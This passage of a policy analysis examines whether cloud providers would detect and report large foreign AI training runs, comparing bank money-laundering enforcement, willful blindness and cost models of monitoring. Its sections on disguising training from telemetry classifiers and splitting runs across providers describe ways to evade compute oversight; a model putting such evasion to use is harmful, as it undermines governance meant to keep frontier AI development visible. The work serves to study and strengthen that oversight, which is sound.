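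Later courts have limited the idea of collective knowledge. In *United States v. LBS Bank-New York* (1990), a federal trial judge in Pennsylvania accepted that employees' knowledge could be added together but held that their intent could not. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004), a securities fraud case, the Fifth Circuit looked for a guilty state of mind in the individual officials responsible for a statement. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the D.C. Circuit rejected a collective-knowledge instruction under the False Claims Act, which prohibits knowingly submitting false bills to the government. The court reasoned that combining pieces of innocent knowledge produces a loose kind of constructive knowledge, which the Act did not allow. None of these decisions overruled the First Circuit, but they make it risky to assume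 that other courts would extend its reasoning to a new statute.

It is easier to attribute to a cloud provider the combined facts its employees know than a belief none of them holds. Suppose a billing clerk knows that 4,000 chips ran almost continuously for eleven weeks, a support engineer knows that the tenant asked how to restart a failed language-model job, and a salesperson knows that the tenant is a foreign laboratory. None of them thinks further about it. Under the First Circuit's approach, the provider knows all three facts. But a standard that requires awareness of a high probability is met only if someone drew the conclusion, and no one did. This matters much less under a "reason to suspect" standard, because the combined facts would make a reasonable provider suspicious.

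### TD Bank and the payments nobody checked

TD Bank, then the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to violate the Bank Secrecy Act and to launder money. According to the Justice Department's announcement, carried in the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), the bank intentionally left most of its payments out of its monitoring software, including all domestic automated clearinghouse transfers (ordinary electronic payments between US bank accounts) and most checks. Between 1 January 2018 and 12 April 2024, 92 percent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored.

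The bank also added no new patterns to its software between 2014 and late 2022. Executives enforced a "flat cost paradigm", so the budget could not grow from year to year even as profits and risks grew. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023. In one scheme, the launderers gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards so that they would keep processing the cash.

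TD Bank agreed to pay the Justice Department about $1.89 billion, made up of a $1.43 billion fine and $452 million in forfeited money. FinCEN imposed a separate $1.3 billion penalty and found that the bank had willfully failed to report thousands of suspicious transactions worth about $1.5 billion. Penalties across agencies totaled about $3.1 billion, according to Fortune's *Feds slap TD Bank with $3.1 billion in fines for money laundering* (2024).

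The charge of failing to maintain a program depended on what TD knew about its own monitoring. Prosecutors did not need to prove that the bank knew about each launderer, and they could hardly have done so because it had not examined most of the payments. The evidence of what it knew about its monitoring was strong. Its regulators and its own auditors had repeatedly raised concerns. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), the bank knowingly spent about a tenth as much on compliance as similar banks. Two senior compliance officials listed keeping the program within its flat budget as an "accomplishment" in their annual self-assessments.

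FinCEN can establish that a bank acted "willfully" in a civil case by showing only reckless disregard or willful blindness, without showing that the bank knew its conduct was illegal. A criminal conviction requires more, as the Bank of New England case illustrates. The money-laundering part of TD's plea involved a different standard, since laundering requires someone to know that the money is dirty. Five TD employees had conspired with a network that deposited money in the United States and withdrew it from cash machines in Colombia.

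One fraud shows why the program charge matters. From 2018 to 2023, TD processed more than 3,000 transactions, worth over $300 million, for a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. The bank began filing reports only after investigators contacted it in 2021, and those reports covered about 1 percent of the suspicious activity. Nearly half of the transactions involved checks, which TD was not properly monitoring. If the law had punished only the failure to report known suspicions, TD's decision to leave checks out of its monitoring would have protected it.

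As part of the settlement, TD agreed to let an independent consultant search its old transactions for any it should have reported. By not examining payments, the bank had therefore only delayed having to learn about them.

### Bank of America's alert thresholds

TD left whole categories of payments unmonitored. Bank of America had a more elaborate monitoring system but set it to produce fewer alerts. On 13 October 2026, the U.S. Treasury announced more than $1.21 billion in penalties against Bank of America. Its money-laundering controls accounted for $1.2 billion of this, including $750 million owed to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The bank admitted that it committed willful violations and failed to report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time, according to *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion in AML and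 Sanctions* (2026).

Monitoring software typically scores activity and opens a case only when the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer cases and fewer investigators. FinCEN found that Bank of America's managers had focused on staffing and probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs, as Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026) recounts. The bank's own tests repeatedly showed that activity below the threshold should have been reported. Yet in 2021 it made a change to the system that it described as "case load reduction", with a "permissible" loss of reports. When it finally lowered the thresholds, it expected investigations to double and estimated that it would need about 750 more staff.

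The OCC found that Bank of America had filed no report for 18 to 44 percent of potentially suspicious activity, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *AML Regulatory Roundup* (2026). In some cases the bank had too few investigators, and in others its software had never opened a case. It also relied too much on police inquiries and tips from other banks, which FinCEN treated as a weakness in the bank's own detection. The bank responded that it had invested billions of dollars and assigned thousands of employees to fighting financial crime, according to ETV Bharat's *US Hits Bank Of America With $1.2 Billion Fine* (2026).

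The case matters for cloud rules because a provider that bought software to detect training runs would also have to choose a threshold. A setting that flags only runs on 20,000 or more chips would miss those on 10,000. A provider could choose that setting under a rule that requires only knowledge, so long as it did not suspect a particular tenant, but under a program rule officials can ask why it did.

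### When banks report too much

These duties led financial firms to file about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the US government's 2023 fiscal year, by FinCEN's count. Banks filed about 80,000 in 1997, soon after the present system began, but the 2023 figure also covers other kinds of firms. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, surveyed 19 banks for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018) and found that investigators had followed up with the banks on a median of about 4 percent of reports. That figure probably understates the reports' value, since investigators can search them in a database without contacting the bank.

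Part of the volume of reports comes from defensive filing, in which a bank reports a transaction to avoid blame and not because the transaction seems likely to be criminal. A bank faces large penalties for failing to file a report and almost none for filing an unnecessary one. The economist Előd Takáts analyzed the consequences in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011).

A simplified version of his argument shows how the incentive works. Suppose a bank thinks there is a probability *p* that a payment is laundering. Filing a report costs *c*. If the payment is laundering and the bank does not report it, the government discovers this with probability *q* and imposes a fine *F*. The bank saves money by filing whenever

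*p* × *q* × *F* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*qF*).

If a report costs $100, the chance of discovery is 10 percent and the fine is $100,000, the bank files whenever it thinks the chance of laundering exceeds 1 percent. If the fine rises to $1 million, it files at 0.1 percent, so the government receives reports on payments that the bank thinks are 99.9 percent likely to be innocent. With a high enough fine, the bank reports everything, and investigators learn no more than if it had reported nothing. The bank also loses much of its reason to monitor, because it would file whatever it found.

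Takáts recommended lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report. Either change would mean that a bank had to be more suspicious before filing was worthwhile. He found US data consistent with his model, since fines and reports had both risen while prosecutions had not kept pace. That is fairly weak evidence, because much else changed in those years, including the government's priorities after the attacks of September 2001. His model also overstates the harm of each weak report when investigators can search for a name in seconds.

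Penalties for a weak program should cause less over-reporting than penalties for individual missed reports, because a bank can defend its program by showing that its methods were reasonable. In practice, regulators use both. TD Bank's penalty covered missed reports as well as its poor program, so a cautious bank still has a reason to file when in doubt.

A bank can also protect itself by closing the accounts of customers who seem risky, a practice known as de-risking. In its 2023 strategy on de-risking, the Treasury Department said the practice most affects small money-transfer companies, charities working in dangerous countries and foreign banks with little US business. Closing an account may move the payments to a firm that watches less closely. FinCEN wrote in the Bank of America case that closure is not the only acceptable response, and that a bank can instead monitor a customer more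 closely or restrict what the customer may do.

Banks also face pressure to keep accounts open. Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026) describes the Trump administration's interest in investigating "debanking", the unfair closing or refusal of accounts. Yet in June 2026 the Justice Department reached a $9.7 million settlement with EagleBank, a community bank, partly because the bank had kept accounts open against its compliance staff's advice. Some of the account holders were the subject of several suspicious activity reports, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Announces $9.7 Million Resolution with Bank Over BSA/AML Compliance Failures* (2026).

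### What the reforms of 2025 and 2026 changed

US regulators have tried to reduce these costs. FinCEN issued guidance in September and October 2025 that it said would cut the burden on banks and produce more useful reports, according to Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End Developments in Anti-Money Laundering*. The October guidance told banks that they need not file a report merely because a customer's cash transactions come close to $10,000, and need not record their reasons for deciding not to file. Since February 2026, banks have not had to recheck a company's owners each time it opens another account, unless new facts cast doubt on the earlier information or the bank's own procedures require a check. In August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted US companies from a separate duty to report their owners to the government.

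The largest change was still only a proposal in late October 2026. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), published in April, would require programs to be "effective" and would separate whether a bank has established a proper program from whether it implements that program. It would limit enforcement over some implementation failures, according to Covington's *FinCEN Proposes Reform of AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026). Debevoise's *From Check-the-Box to Effectiveness* (2026) explains that bank supervisors would have to consult FinCEN before taking significant action, and that the rule would take effect 12 months after FinCEN finalized it. In the proposal, FinCEN accepts that no bank can detect every illicit payment, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026).

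Haque (2026), in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, describes a debate over whether this would make supervision smarter or weaker. Much depends on where regulators draw the line between a program's design and its implementation. If a bank has good written policies but a badly chosen alert threshold, regulators must decide which of the two is flawed. A narrow view of design would make thresholds like Bank of America's harder to punish.

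None of these measures changed the "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" trigger, which was still in the regulations in August 2026. Enforcement also continued, and that month FinCEN fined the broker UBS Financial Services $125 million. Troutman notes that a central reason was that the firm failed to monitor more than 50,000 foreign-currency transfers after a 2018 order had identified the problem.

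### What the 2024 proposal left out

BIS borrowed the customer identification program from banking for its 2024 cloud proposal, but not transaction monitoring. The proposal differed from bank law in most of the features that discourage ignorance.

| | Banks | Cloud providers under the 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Identify customers | Required | Required |
| Look for reportable activity | Required | Not required for training runs |
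| State of mind that triggers a report | Knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect | Sure, or aware of a high probability |
| Size threshold | Usually $5,000 | Technical conditions that BIS had not yet published |
| Deadline | 30 days from detection, or up to 60 if there is no suspect | 15 days from the transaction or from knowledge of it |
| Telling the customer about the report | Forbidden | Allowed |
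| Penalty for weak detection | Yes, even if no laundering occurred | Apparently none |

BIS could not have just copied the missing parts, because banks and cloud providers see different things. To make a payment, a bank must process the payer, the recipient, the amount and the date, so the payment order already contains most of the information it needs for monitoring. A cloud provider can run a workload without reading it. To learn what the tenant is doing, it must infer this from indirect signs such as chip use, or inspect work that the tenant expects to keep private. The difference is one of degree, because a bank must also infer the crime behind a payment from patterns, but it starts with better evidence.

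Because launderers are hiding a crime, a payment with no apparent lawful purpose is a reasonable sign of laundering. Training a large model is usually lawful, and a laboratory that rents thousands of chips to do it has an obvious business reason, so searching for unexplained behavior as banks do would miss most reportable runs. A cloud rule would have to tell providers to look for training itself.

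Defensive filing might be a smaller problem for cloud providers than for banks, because only a few tenants rent enough chips to train the largest models. But read literally, "could result" in the 2024 proposal would have given providers reason to report nearly every large foreign rental, and investigators would have had to pick out the training runs.

Examiners also regularly review banks' programs, and their warnings to TD became evidence against it. The 2024 proposal would have let the Commerce Department assess providers, but only at its discretion. If BIS had added a duty to monitor but no regular examinations, officials would often have lacked the written warnings that prove a firm knew its monitoring was poor.

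## What a provider can see, and whether inability is an excuse

Without reading a tenant's program, a cloud provider learns a good deal about the tenant from its own sales staff, invoices and equipment. If that information points clearly to a large training run, the provider will struggle to persuade officials that none of its staff suspected one. If the provider has arranged its business so that it never receives the information, officials have to decide whether it did so to avoid knowing.

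### Signals outside the tenant's files

Heim and colleagues think a provider's ordinary records can reveal a large training run. They based this view partly on interviews with six cloud companies between October 2023 and February 2024, and on the privacy policies of several. Sales staff and support engineers learn more by talking to the customer.

| Source | What it can show | Whether a tenant can disguise it |
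|---|---|---|
| Contract and sales talks | Stated purpose, deadlines, need for linked chips | Yes, by lying |
| Identity and payment records | Who is paying, and from where | Yes, with false papers or a third party |
| Number and type of chips | Whether a large run is possible at all | Hardly |
| Hours of use | An upper limit on the computing done | Hardly |
| Network traffic between machines | Whether the machines are working on one job | Partly, at a cost in speed |
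| Power use | How hard the chips are working, and how steadily | Partly, at a cost in speed |
| Support tickets | What software failed, and what the tenant was trying to do | Yes, by not asking for help |

A cloud provider knows how many chips a tenant rents, even if the tenant lies to its sales staff. Heim and colleagues expected the largest training runs of 2024 to be recognizable in other ways too. Such a run would keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic among them and little traffic to the internet. A cluster that answers questions from the public would instead exchange data with its users all day and be busier when they are awake.

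How much a provider can see also depends on what it sells. If it divides a server into virtual machines, its own software runs underneath the tenant's and can take readings. On a "baremetal" server, the tenant is responsible for all the software, so the provider must rely mainly on readings from the network, which it still controls, and the power supply.

### Measuring a rental against 10²⁶

The most useful signals are also the simplest. The number of operations a tenant can perform is

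operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time,

where utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip actually achieves. In large training runs it is often around a third, because chips spend time waiting for data. A provider knows the chips and the time from its billing records. It can assume a utilization of 100 percent to find the most a tenant could possibly have done, or about 35 percent for a realistic estimate.

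A tenant running 25,000 H100 chips at 35 percent utilization performs 8.75 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, given a peak of about 10¹⁵ per chip. At that rate, it reaches the 10²⁶-operation threshold in Executive Order 14110 after about 11.4 million seconds, or 132 days. The table compares this tenant with a much smaller one and with two rentals from earlier examples.

| Rental | Share of 10²⁶ at full speed | Share of 10²⁶ at 35 percent |
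|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips for 30 days | 3% | 1% |
| 4,000 chips for eleven weeks | 27% | 9% |
| 20,000 chips for six months | 314% | 110% |
| 25,000 chips for 132 days | 285% | 100% |

The provider can rule out the two smaller tenants without knowing anything about their work, and it can rule out most of its other customers by checking how much they have spent. At full speed, 10²⁶ operations take about 1.16 million H100-days, which would cost $56 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. A tenant that has spent less than that on H100s cannot have crossed the threshold on this provider's machines. At 35 percent utilization the cost would be about $159 million, and few customers spend that much on one cluster.

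A cautious provider would halve the $56 million, because an H100 performs roughly twice as many operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, which some developers use for part of their training. Newer chips are faster and need their own figures. Heim and colleagues made a similar estimate in 2024, of about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilization. By the arithmetic used here, those chips would perform 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and about 38,000 would be enough to reach 10²⁶.

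Billing data cannot prove that a tenant crossed the threshold. The tenant with 25,000 chips might be training ten smaller models or running a finished model for millions of users. The provider can use the calculation only to identify the few customers it would need to ask.

A tenant can also split a run between accounts or providers so that no single rental looks large enough. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues thought that a next-generation model using ten times the threshold's computing would have to be split among more than ten providers. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, assume that fewer than ten companies can host training on that scale. But a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations would need only three providers. Seferis and Fist conclude that regulators could probably detect such splitting if providers recorded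 basic usage figures, identified their customers, and reported large jobs to one another or to a central body. Only part of that reporting existed when they wrote. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), newer training methods let distant machines exchange data less often, which makes splitting much more practical.

Under a knowledge trigger, a provider that hosts a third of such a run usually has nothing to report, because it sees only a rental below the threshold and the law does not attribute its competitors' records to it. It would have something to report if the tenant mentioned the other clusters, or if it noticed heavy, regular traffic to a rival's data center and understood that the run was split across providers.

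### Telling training from other work

For the few tenants that are large enough, the provider has to find out whether they are training a model. When Heim and colleagues reviewed the subject, researchers had built classifiers (programs that learn to sort examples into categories) that used records of ordinary chip activity to tell apart ten kinds of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues were cautious about this result because researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, under tidier conditions than those in a commercial cloud, and because even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

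The methods have since improved. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine basic readings that Nvidia chips report, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the other work as training. It did not slow the chips or look at the tenant's code or data.

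A 3 percent error rate still matters when training is rare. Suppose a provider has 400 foreign tenants, two of which are training models. The classifier would probably catch both, but it would also flag about 12 others. An employee could sort out the 14 cases in a few days, but if software automatically reported each one to the government, most of the reports would be mistaken. The classifier also flags training of any size, including a student's small experiment, so it makes sense to apply it only to tenants whose bills show they could have reached the threshold.

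Tenants who want to avoid a report can disguise their work, for example by mixing training with other tasks or running the chips below their capacity. Rahman and Tajdari tested this in five rounds, inventing new disguises and then retraining the classifier on them. The classifier caught jobs that used several chips at once at least 99.6 percent of the time, even when it had not been trained on that disguise. It did worst against disguises built by someone who had studied how it worked, catching between 43 and 87 percent of those.

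Disguising training also slows it down. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded five seconds at a time. From the power draw alone, they could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 percent accuracy. Training, unlike inference, includes a step that updates the model's parameters, and this step is recognizable in the power signal. The four disguises they tried cut training speed by between 28 and 69 percent. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the others. It detected three of the four at least 99 percent of the time and the fourth 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule that looked for the update step raised detection of the fourth to at least 98 percent.

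If the same losses applied to the tenant with 25,000 chips, its run would take 184 to 431 days instead of 132, and its bill would rise from $159 million to between $221 million and $518 million. A laboratory with a strong enough reason might pay that. But the longer rental would make the account stand out more in the billing records, which the disguise does not hide.

Gargiulo and Kulp used a probe partly because whoever controls a machine can forge the readings its chips report. Forgery is a serious problem when a regulator is checking a data center's owner. It matters less when a provider is checking a tenant, who usually controls only its own software, although a bare-metal tenant has more room to interfere. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. (2026) examined the harder case, where neither the machine nor its owner can be trusted, and inferred how busy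 a chip was from timing and memory measurements.

Nobody appears to have published such a test on a cluster close to the size that matters. Gargiulo and Kulp used one chip and models of up to 21 billion parameters, and Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips together. Larger runs are probably easier to recognize because their chips must exchange so much data, but that is an extrapolation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the difference between training and inference may also shrink. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model produces many trial answers and learns from the ones that score well, so much of its training consists of inference.

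### The industry's case

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition told the Commerce Department in April 2024 that, contrary to what the proposal assumed, cloud providers "do not have the means to monitor customer workloads", so it wanted them to be able to rely on customers' own statements. It argued that even if providers could monitor the software, they are infrastructure companies and mostly do not employ people who could judge whether a model met the government's technical conditions. As a precedent for relying on customers' statements generally, it cited federal rules that let video distributors trust a programmer's certificate unless they knew or should have known it was false.

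BSA (2024), a trade group for software companies whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, objected that the reports required facts providers often lack. Many providers deliberately limit their access to customers' data to keep it private and secure, and many have contracts that forbid them to look except in narrow circumstances. A provider would therefore not know, for example, about the past break-ins that the report had to list. BSA also said that providers had no technical way to tell what a customer was using a large amount of computing for. It added that under the US Stored Communications Act, a provider generally may not give the government customer records without a subpoena or court order, or the content of communications without a warrant.

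BSA is right about the contents of the report, but reading customers' files to fill the gaps would be a poor solution. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) doubts that monitoring the content of cloud users' work at the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable, even with privacy-preserving techniques. The Coalition is also right that usage data reveals little about what a finished model can do. A provider may see that a tenant is training a very large model without learning whether it is a language model that could help a hacker or a weather model.

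The broader claim, that providers cannot tell when a customer is training a model, is weaker. Most of the Coalition's members are small or medium-sized businesses, and a company that owns 500 chips does not need to monitor its tenants, because none of them could reach 10²⁶ operations in a reasonable time. The companies that could host a reportable run are much better equipped to detect one. According to Heim and colleagues, providers often already study customers' workloads to improve their services, and Microsoft, Google and Alibaba have published research based on records of these workloads. BSA's statement about technical ability was more reasonable in 2024 than it is now, since Rahman and Tajdari have released a classifier that needs only standard readings.

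BIS's definition of knowledge requires awareness, so a provider has a complete defense to a charge of failing to report a training run if it could not see the run, or if it could have seen it but never looked. The case is harder when the provider made itself unable to see the run.

### Four ways to see less

Confidential computing lets chips such as the H100 run a job inside a "trusted execution environment", a protected area whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. Banks and hospitals have obvious uses for this, and cloud companies were increasingly offering it by 2024. It hides the tenant's code and data but not the size of the rental, the hours or the electricity bill, so the provider can still do the calculation against 10²⁶. It could even give a provider more information. Heim and colleagues describe how a customer might use it to prove one fact about a job, such as how much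 computing it used, without revealing anything else, though nobody had fully tested this in commercial use when they wrote.

Short log retention limits what a provider can reconstruct later. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to keep customers' identity records for two years after an account closed or was last used. BSA asked for a maximum of 90 days, arguing that stored personal data attracts thieves and that long retention would cause friction with allies who want companies to keep as little data as possible. If a provider also deleted its usage logs after 90 days, it would never hold a full record of the 132-day run. At any one time, its logs would cover at most about 6.8 × 10²⁵ operations, two thirds of the threshold. But its invoices would still show the whole rental, and employees who had read the logs before deletion would still know what they had learned from them.

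When a provider separates its teams, each employee may have only some of the relevant information. Some separation is ordinary security, since salespeople should not be able to browse customers' data. But separating the sales staff, who hear about a tenant's plans, from the staff who file reports does little to protect the customer. Officials might treat the employees' combined knowledge as the provider's, as the First Circuit did with the Bank of New England, but other courts have been wary of that approach.

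When a provider sells through a reseller, the provider sees the machines while the reseller knows the customer. BSA says that providers have no view into a reseller's environment. According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, resellers often guard customer information as a valuable asset and would be harmed by having to share it with their supplier. If a US reseller rents 25,000 chips and passes them all to one tenant, the provider may suspect a very large training run without knowing that the tenant is foreign. The 2024 proposal therefore placed reporting duties on resellers as well.

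### Before and after a red flag

A provider that adopts any of these arrangements for all its customers, years before the tenant in question signs up, has a good defense to a claim of willful blindness. It had no belief about a tenant it had never heard of, so the first part of the Supreme Court's test is not met. It also had independent reasons for the design, because customers pay for privacy, stolen data harms them, and a company that keeps less data has less that can be stolen. Treating such a design as knowledge would punish providers for good security and push them toward inspecting everyone.

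Privacy is a weaker excuse once a provider becomes suspicious. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Heredia* ruling on motive, respect for trade secrets would probably not excuse a provider that strongly suspects a tenant, at least if it could have learned more without breaking a law or contract. It often could have, because it can question the tenant without opening any files.

Suppose the foreign tenant with 25,000 chips starts work on 1 March. On 10 March an engineer tells the account manager that the traffic between machines looks like the training of a very large language model, and the manager agrees that it almost certainly is. Two days later the manager moves the tenant to confidential computing, which the tenant had not requested, and cuts log retention for that one account to a week. Although a hospital might use the same technology, adopting it here is probably the deliberate act that the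 Supreme Court's test requires. Sending the tenant to a friendly reseller to stop receiving its support tickets would create much the same difficulty for the manager.

The case is closer if the tenant is the one who asks for confidential computing on 12 March. Many customers want it, and the provider would be fulfilling an ordinary order. But the manager already believed that the run was reportable and agreed to receive less information about it. The Seventh Circuit's differing decisions about the gambler's landlord and the container shipper leave open whether agreeing to that is more than a failure to be curious. The question would hardly matter under BIS's definition, because the manager was already aware on 10 March of a high probability that the run was reportable.

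BIS's definition is much less useful against a provider that acts before it suspects anyone. For example, a reporting rule might take effect in June, and in July a provider's lawyers might advise it to stop collecting per-customer power and network readings, because a company that sees less has less to report. If the provider followed this advice for every account, its emails would prove that it deliberately chose to stay ignorant. But officials could not establish willful blindness or awareness of a high probability, because nobody there believed that any particular tenant was training a reportable model.

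BIS's guidance for exporters comes closer to covering this provider. In it, BIS tells firms not to cut off information that would normally reach them, and the readings had normally reached the provider until July. But the 2024 proposal did not include that guidance, and a competitor that had never collected the readings would not have cut off any information.

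## Whether a provider gains by looking

The lawyers who told a provider to stop collecting power and network readings assumed that the provider was better off not knowing. They were right if officials can rarely treat a provider that doesn't look as having known, and if the provider would lose a lot by finding a reportable run.

### A model with invented figures

Suppose a foreign tenant wants to rent a large cluster. The provider can check whether the tenant is training a reportable model, or it can rent out the chips without asking. The figures below are invented.

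| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the tenant's run must be reported | 0.2 |
| *q* | Chance that the government discovers an unreported run | 0.3 |
| *b* | Chance that a provider that did not look is then held to have known | Depends on the rule |
| *L* | Penalty | $20 million |
| *c* | Cost of looking | $50,000 |
| *R* | Profit lost if the provider finds the run and reports it | $5 million |

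*R* is based on the assumption that the tenant leaves because of the report. The model also assumes that looking always reveals the truth and that a provider reports any reportable run it finds.

A provider that looks pays *c* for certain and loses *R* in the one case in five where there is something to report:

*c* + *p* × *R* = $50,000 + 0.2 × $5 million = $1.05 million.

A provider that does not look pays only if the run was reportable, the government discovers it, and officials establish that the provider knew:

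*q* × *p* × *b* × *L* = 0.3 × 0.2 × *b* × $20 million = *b* × $1.2 million.

The provider looks if the second amount is larger than the first.

| What the rule counts as knowledge | *b* | Cost of not looking | Cost of looking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only actual knowledge | 0 | $0 | $1.05 million | Not looking |
| Willful blindness too, but officials can seldom prove it | 0.25 | $0.3 million | $1.05 million | Not looking |
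| Knowledge presumed | 1 | $1.2 million | $1.05 million | Looking |

Even with a presumption of knowledge, looking is only $150,000 cheaper than not looking. Officials would have to succeed in more than seven of every eight cases against providers that don't look (*b* above 0.875) before looking saved money, so a presumption that providers could often rebut might not be enough.

Better monitoring software would not change much, because the $50,000 for monitoring is less than a twentieth of the cost of looking. Even if the software were free, *b* would have to exceed five sixths for the provider to gain by looking, because most of the cost comes from losing the customer. If reports were confidential and every competitor had to file them too, fewer tenants would leave, and *R* would fall. With *b* at 0.25, the provider would look once *R* fell below $1.25 million. To get the same result through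 penalties alone, *L* would have to rise above $70 million. The 2024 proposal, which capped penalties at twice the value of the transaction, would have allowed that only on contracts worth more than $35 million, where the provider would also have more profit to lose.

The condition for looking can also be written as

*p* × (*q* × *b* × *L* − *R*) > *c*.

If the part in brackets is negative, looking is not worthwhile at any value of *p*. When *b* is 0.25, that part is −$3.5 million, so the provider expects to lose more by checking a tenant that is more likely to be training a reportable model. When *b* is 1, it is $1 million, and the provider checks every tenant with more than a 5 percent chance of a reportable run.

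In reality, *b* would rise with *p*. Under BIS's definition, a provider that thought a reportable run was 90 percent likely would already have knowledge, so not looking would not protect it. A provider therefore gains most from not looking when it thinks a reportable run is quite possible but not highly probable.

In the model, a provider that finds a reportable run and hides it faces an expected penalty of *q* × *L*, or $6 million, which is more than the $5 million it would lose by reporting. If the government discovered only one unreported run in five, the expected penalty would be $4 million, and a provider that cared only about money would stay silent. It would not look for reportable runs either, even with *b* at 1, so a rule too weak to make providers report what they know is also too weak to make them look.

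### Refusing the customer

The provider can also refuse the tenant. If an innocent tenant would bring the same $5 million in profit, refusing costs the provider that profit, far more than either of the other choices costs. Refusing is better than looking only when the profit is below $62,500, and a reportable run could hardly fit in an account that small.

The comparison changes if the provider cannot look. A tenant on "baremetal" servers might decline to answer questions, and the provider would then have to choose between renting without looking and refusing. With *b* at 1 and a penalty of $100 million, renting without looking costs $6 million and refusing costs $5 million. The provider would refuse the tenant even though there was an 80 percent chance it had nothing to report. Banks close accounts for the same reason. The government would learn nothing from the refusal, and the tenant might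 find another provider in a country whose companies don't report to Washington. A provider could also file a report on every large tenant without looking, as banks do when they file defensively.

### What the model leaves out

Concern for its reputation gives a provider a reason to look, whatever knowledge standard the law sets. If newspapers reported that the provider had hosted a dangerous model without noticing, it could lose other customers. Under a rule limited to actual knowledge, and assuming this happens whenever the government discovers an unreported run, the damage would have to exceed $17.5 million for the provider to gain by looking.

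Some managers would also want the government to know about a dangerous model. Under the same rule, they would gain by looking only if they valued each report at more than $5.25 million to the company. A firm that sells to the Pentagon or whose founders worry about AI might value reports that highly, but a small reseller probably would not.

Employees who tip off BIS raise both *q* and *b*. If the prospect of a tip raised *q* to 0.6 and *b* to 0.5, not looking would cost $1.2 million, the same as under a presumption.

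The model also treats the provider as having one set of interests. A salesperson on commission loses income if the tenant leaves but doesn't pay the company's fine. A company might therefore look less than its own interests would justify.

### Liability that discourages looking

Economists of law noticed this kind of problem well before cloud computing. Jennifer Arlen's *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) examined the American rule that a company is criminally liable for crimes its employees commit on the job. The usual argument for the rule is that it makes companies police their staff. Arlen pointed out that policing saves a company money by deterring some employees, but also makes the government more likely to discover the crimes that still happen, which the company then pays for.

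An internal audit can increase a company's expected penalties even if it reduces wrongdoing. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's employees pay ten bribes a year, the government discovers one in ten, and each discovery costs the company $1 million. The company can expect to lose $1 million a year. An internal audit team cuts the bribes to six, but its files and interviews help the government discover three in ten. The expected loss rises to $1.8 million, and the company also has to pay the auditors. A larger fine would widen the gap. Arlen considered remedies such as lower penalties for companies that police themselves and limits on using a company's own investigation against it.

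A cloud provider has even less reason to monitor than Arlen's company, which gains from its audit team because audits reduce crime by its employees. The provider's monitoring prevents no violation by the tenant, since training the model is usually lawful. It only obliges the provider to report a fact that it would otherwise have no duty to report.

Steven Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, asked when liability leads people to find out how dangerous their activities are. He concluded that strict liability gives the right incentive.

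In an invented example, a factory stores a chemical that has a 10 percent chance of being toxic. If it is toxic, a leak will cause $1 million of harm unless the factory installs a $200,000 liner. A test costs $30,000. Without the test, the liner isn't worth buying, and the expected harm is $100,000. With the test, the factory buys the liner only if the chemical is toxic, so its expected cost is $30,000 plus a tenth of $200,000, or $50,000. Under strict liability, the factory bears the $100,000 itself if it doesn't test, so it tests. If it is liable only when it knew the chemical was toxic, it pays nothing by skipping the test and has no reason to test.

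The cloud provider without a presumption is in the position of the second factory. Setting *b* at 1 moves it toward strict liability. Even then, a factory that discovers a toxic chemical can protect itself by buying a liner, while a provider that discovers a reportable run has to file a report, which benefits the public and may lose the provider its customer. The public's benefit affects the provider's calculation only through the penalty.

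*Corporate Criminal Liability*, a chapter on how to deter corporate crime, contrasts laws against intentional wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, with environmental rules that use criminal law to make firms invest in preventing harm. A rule requiring cloud providers to report AI training is closer to the environmental rules, because the government wants providers to spend money on finding out about the training. But a rule that applies only when a provider has actual knowledge follows the model of laws against intentional wrongdoing.

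### Experiments on chosen ignorance

The economic argument is that firms avoid facts because knowing them is expensive. Experiments suggest that many people also avoid facts when knowing them is free and won't get them punished.

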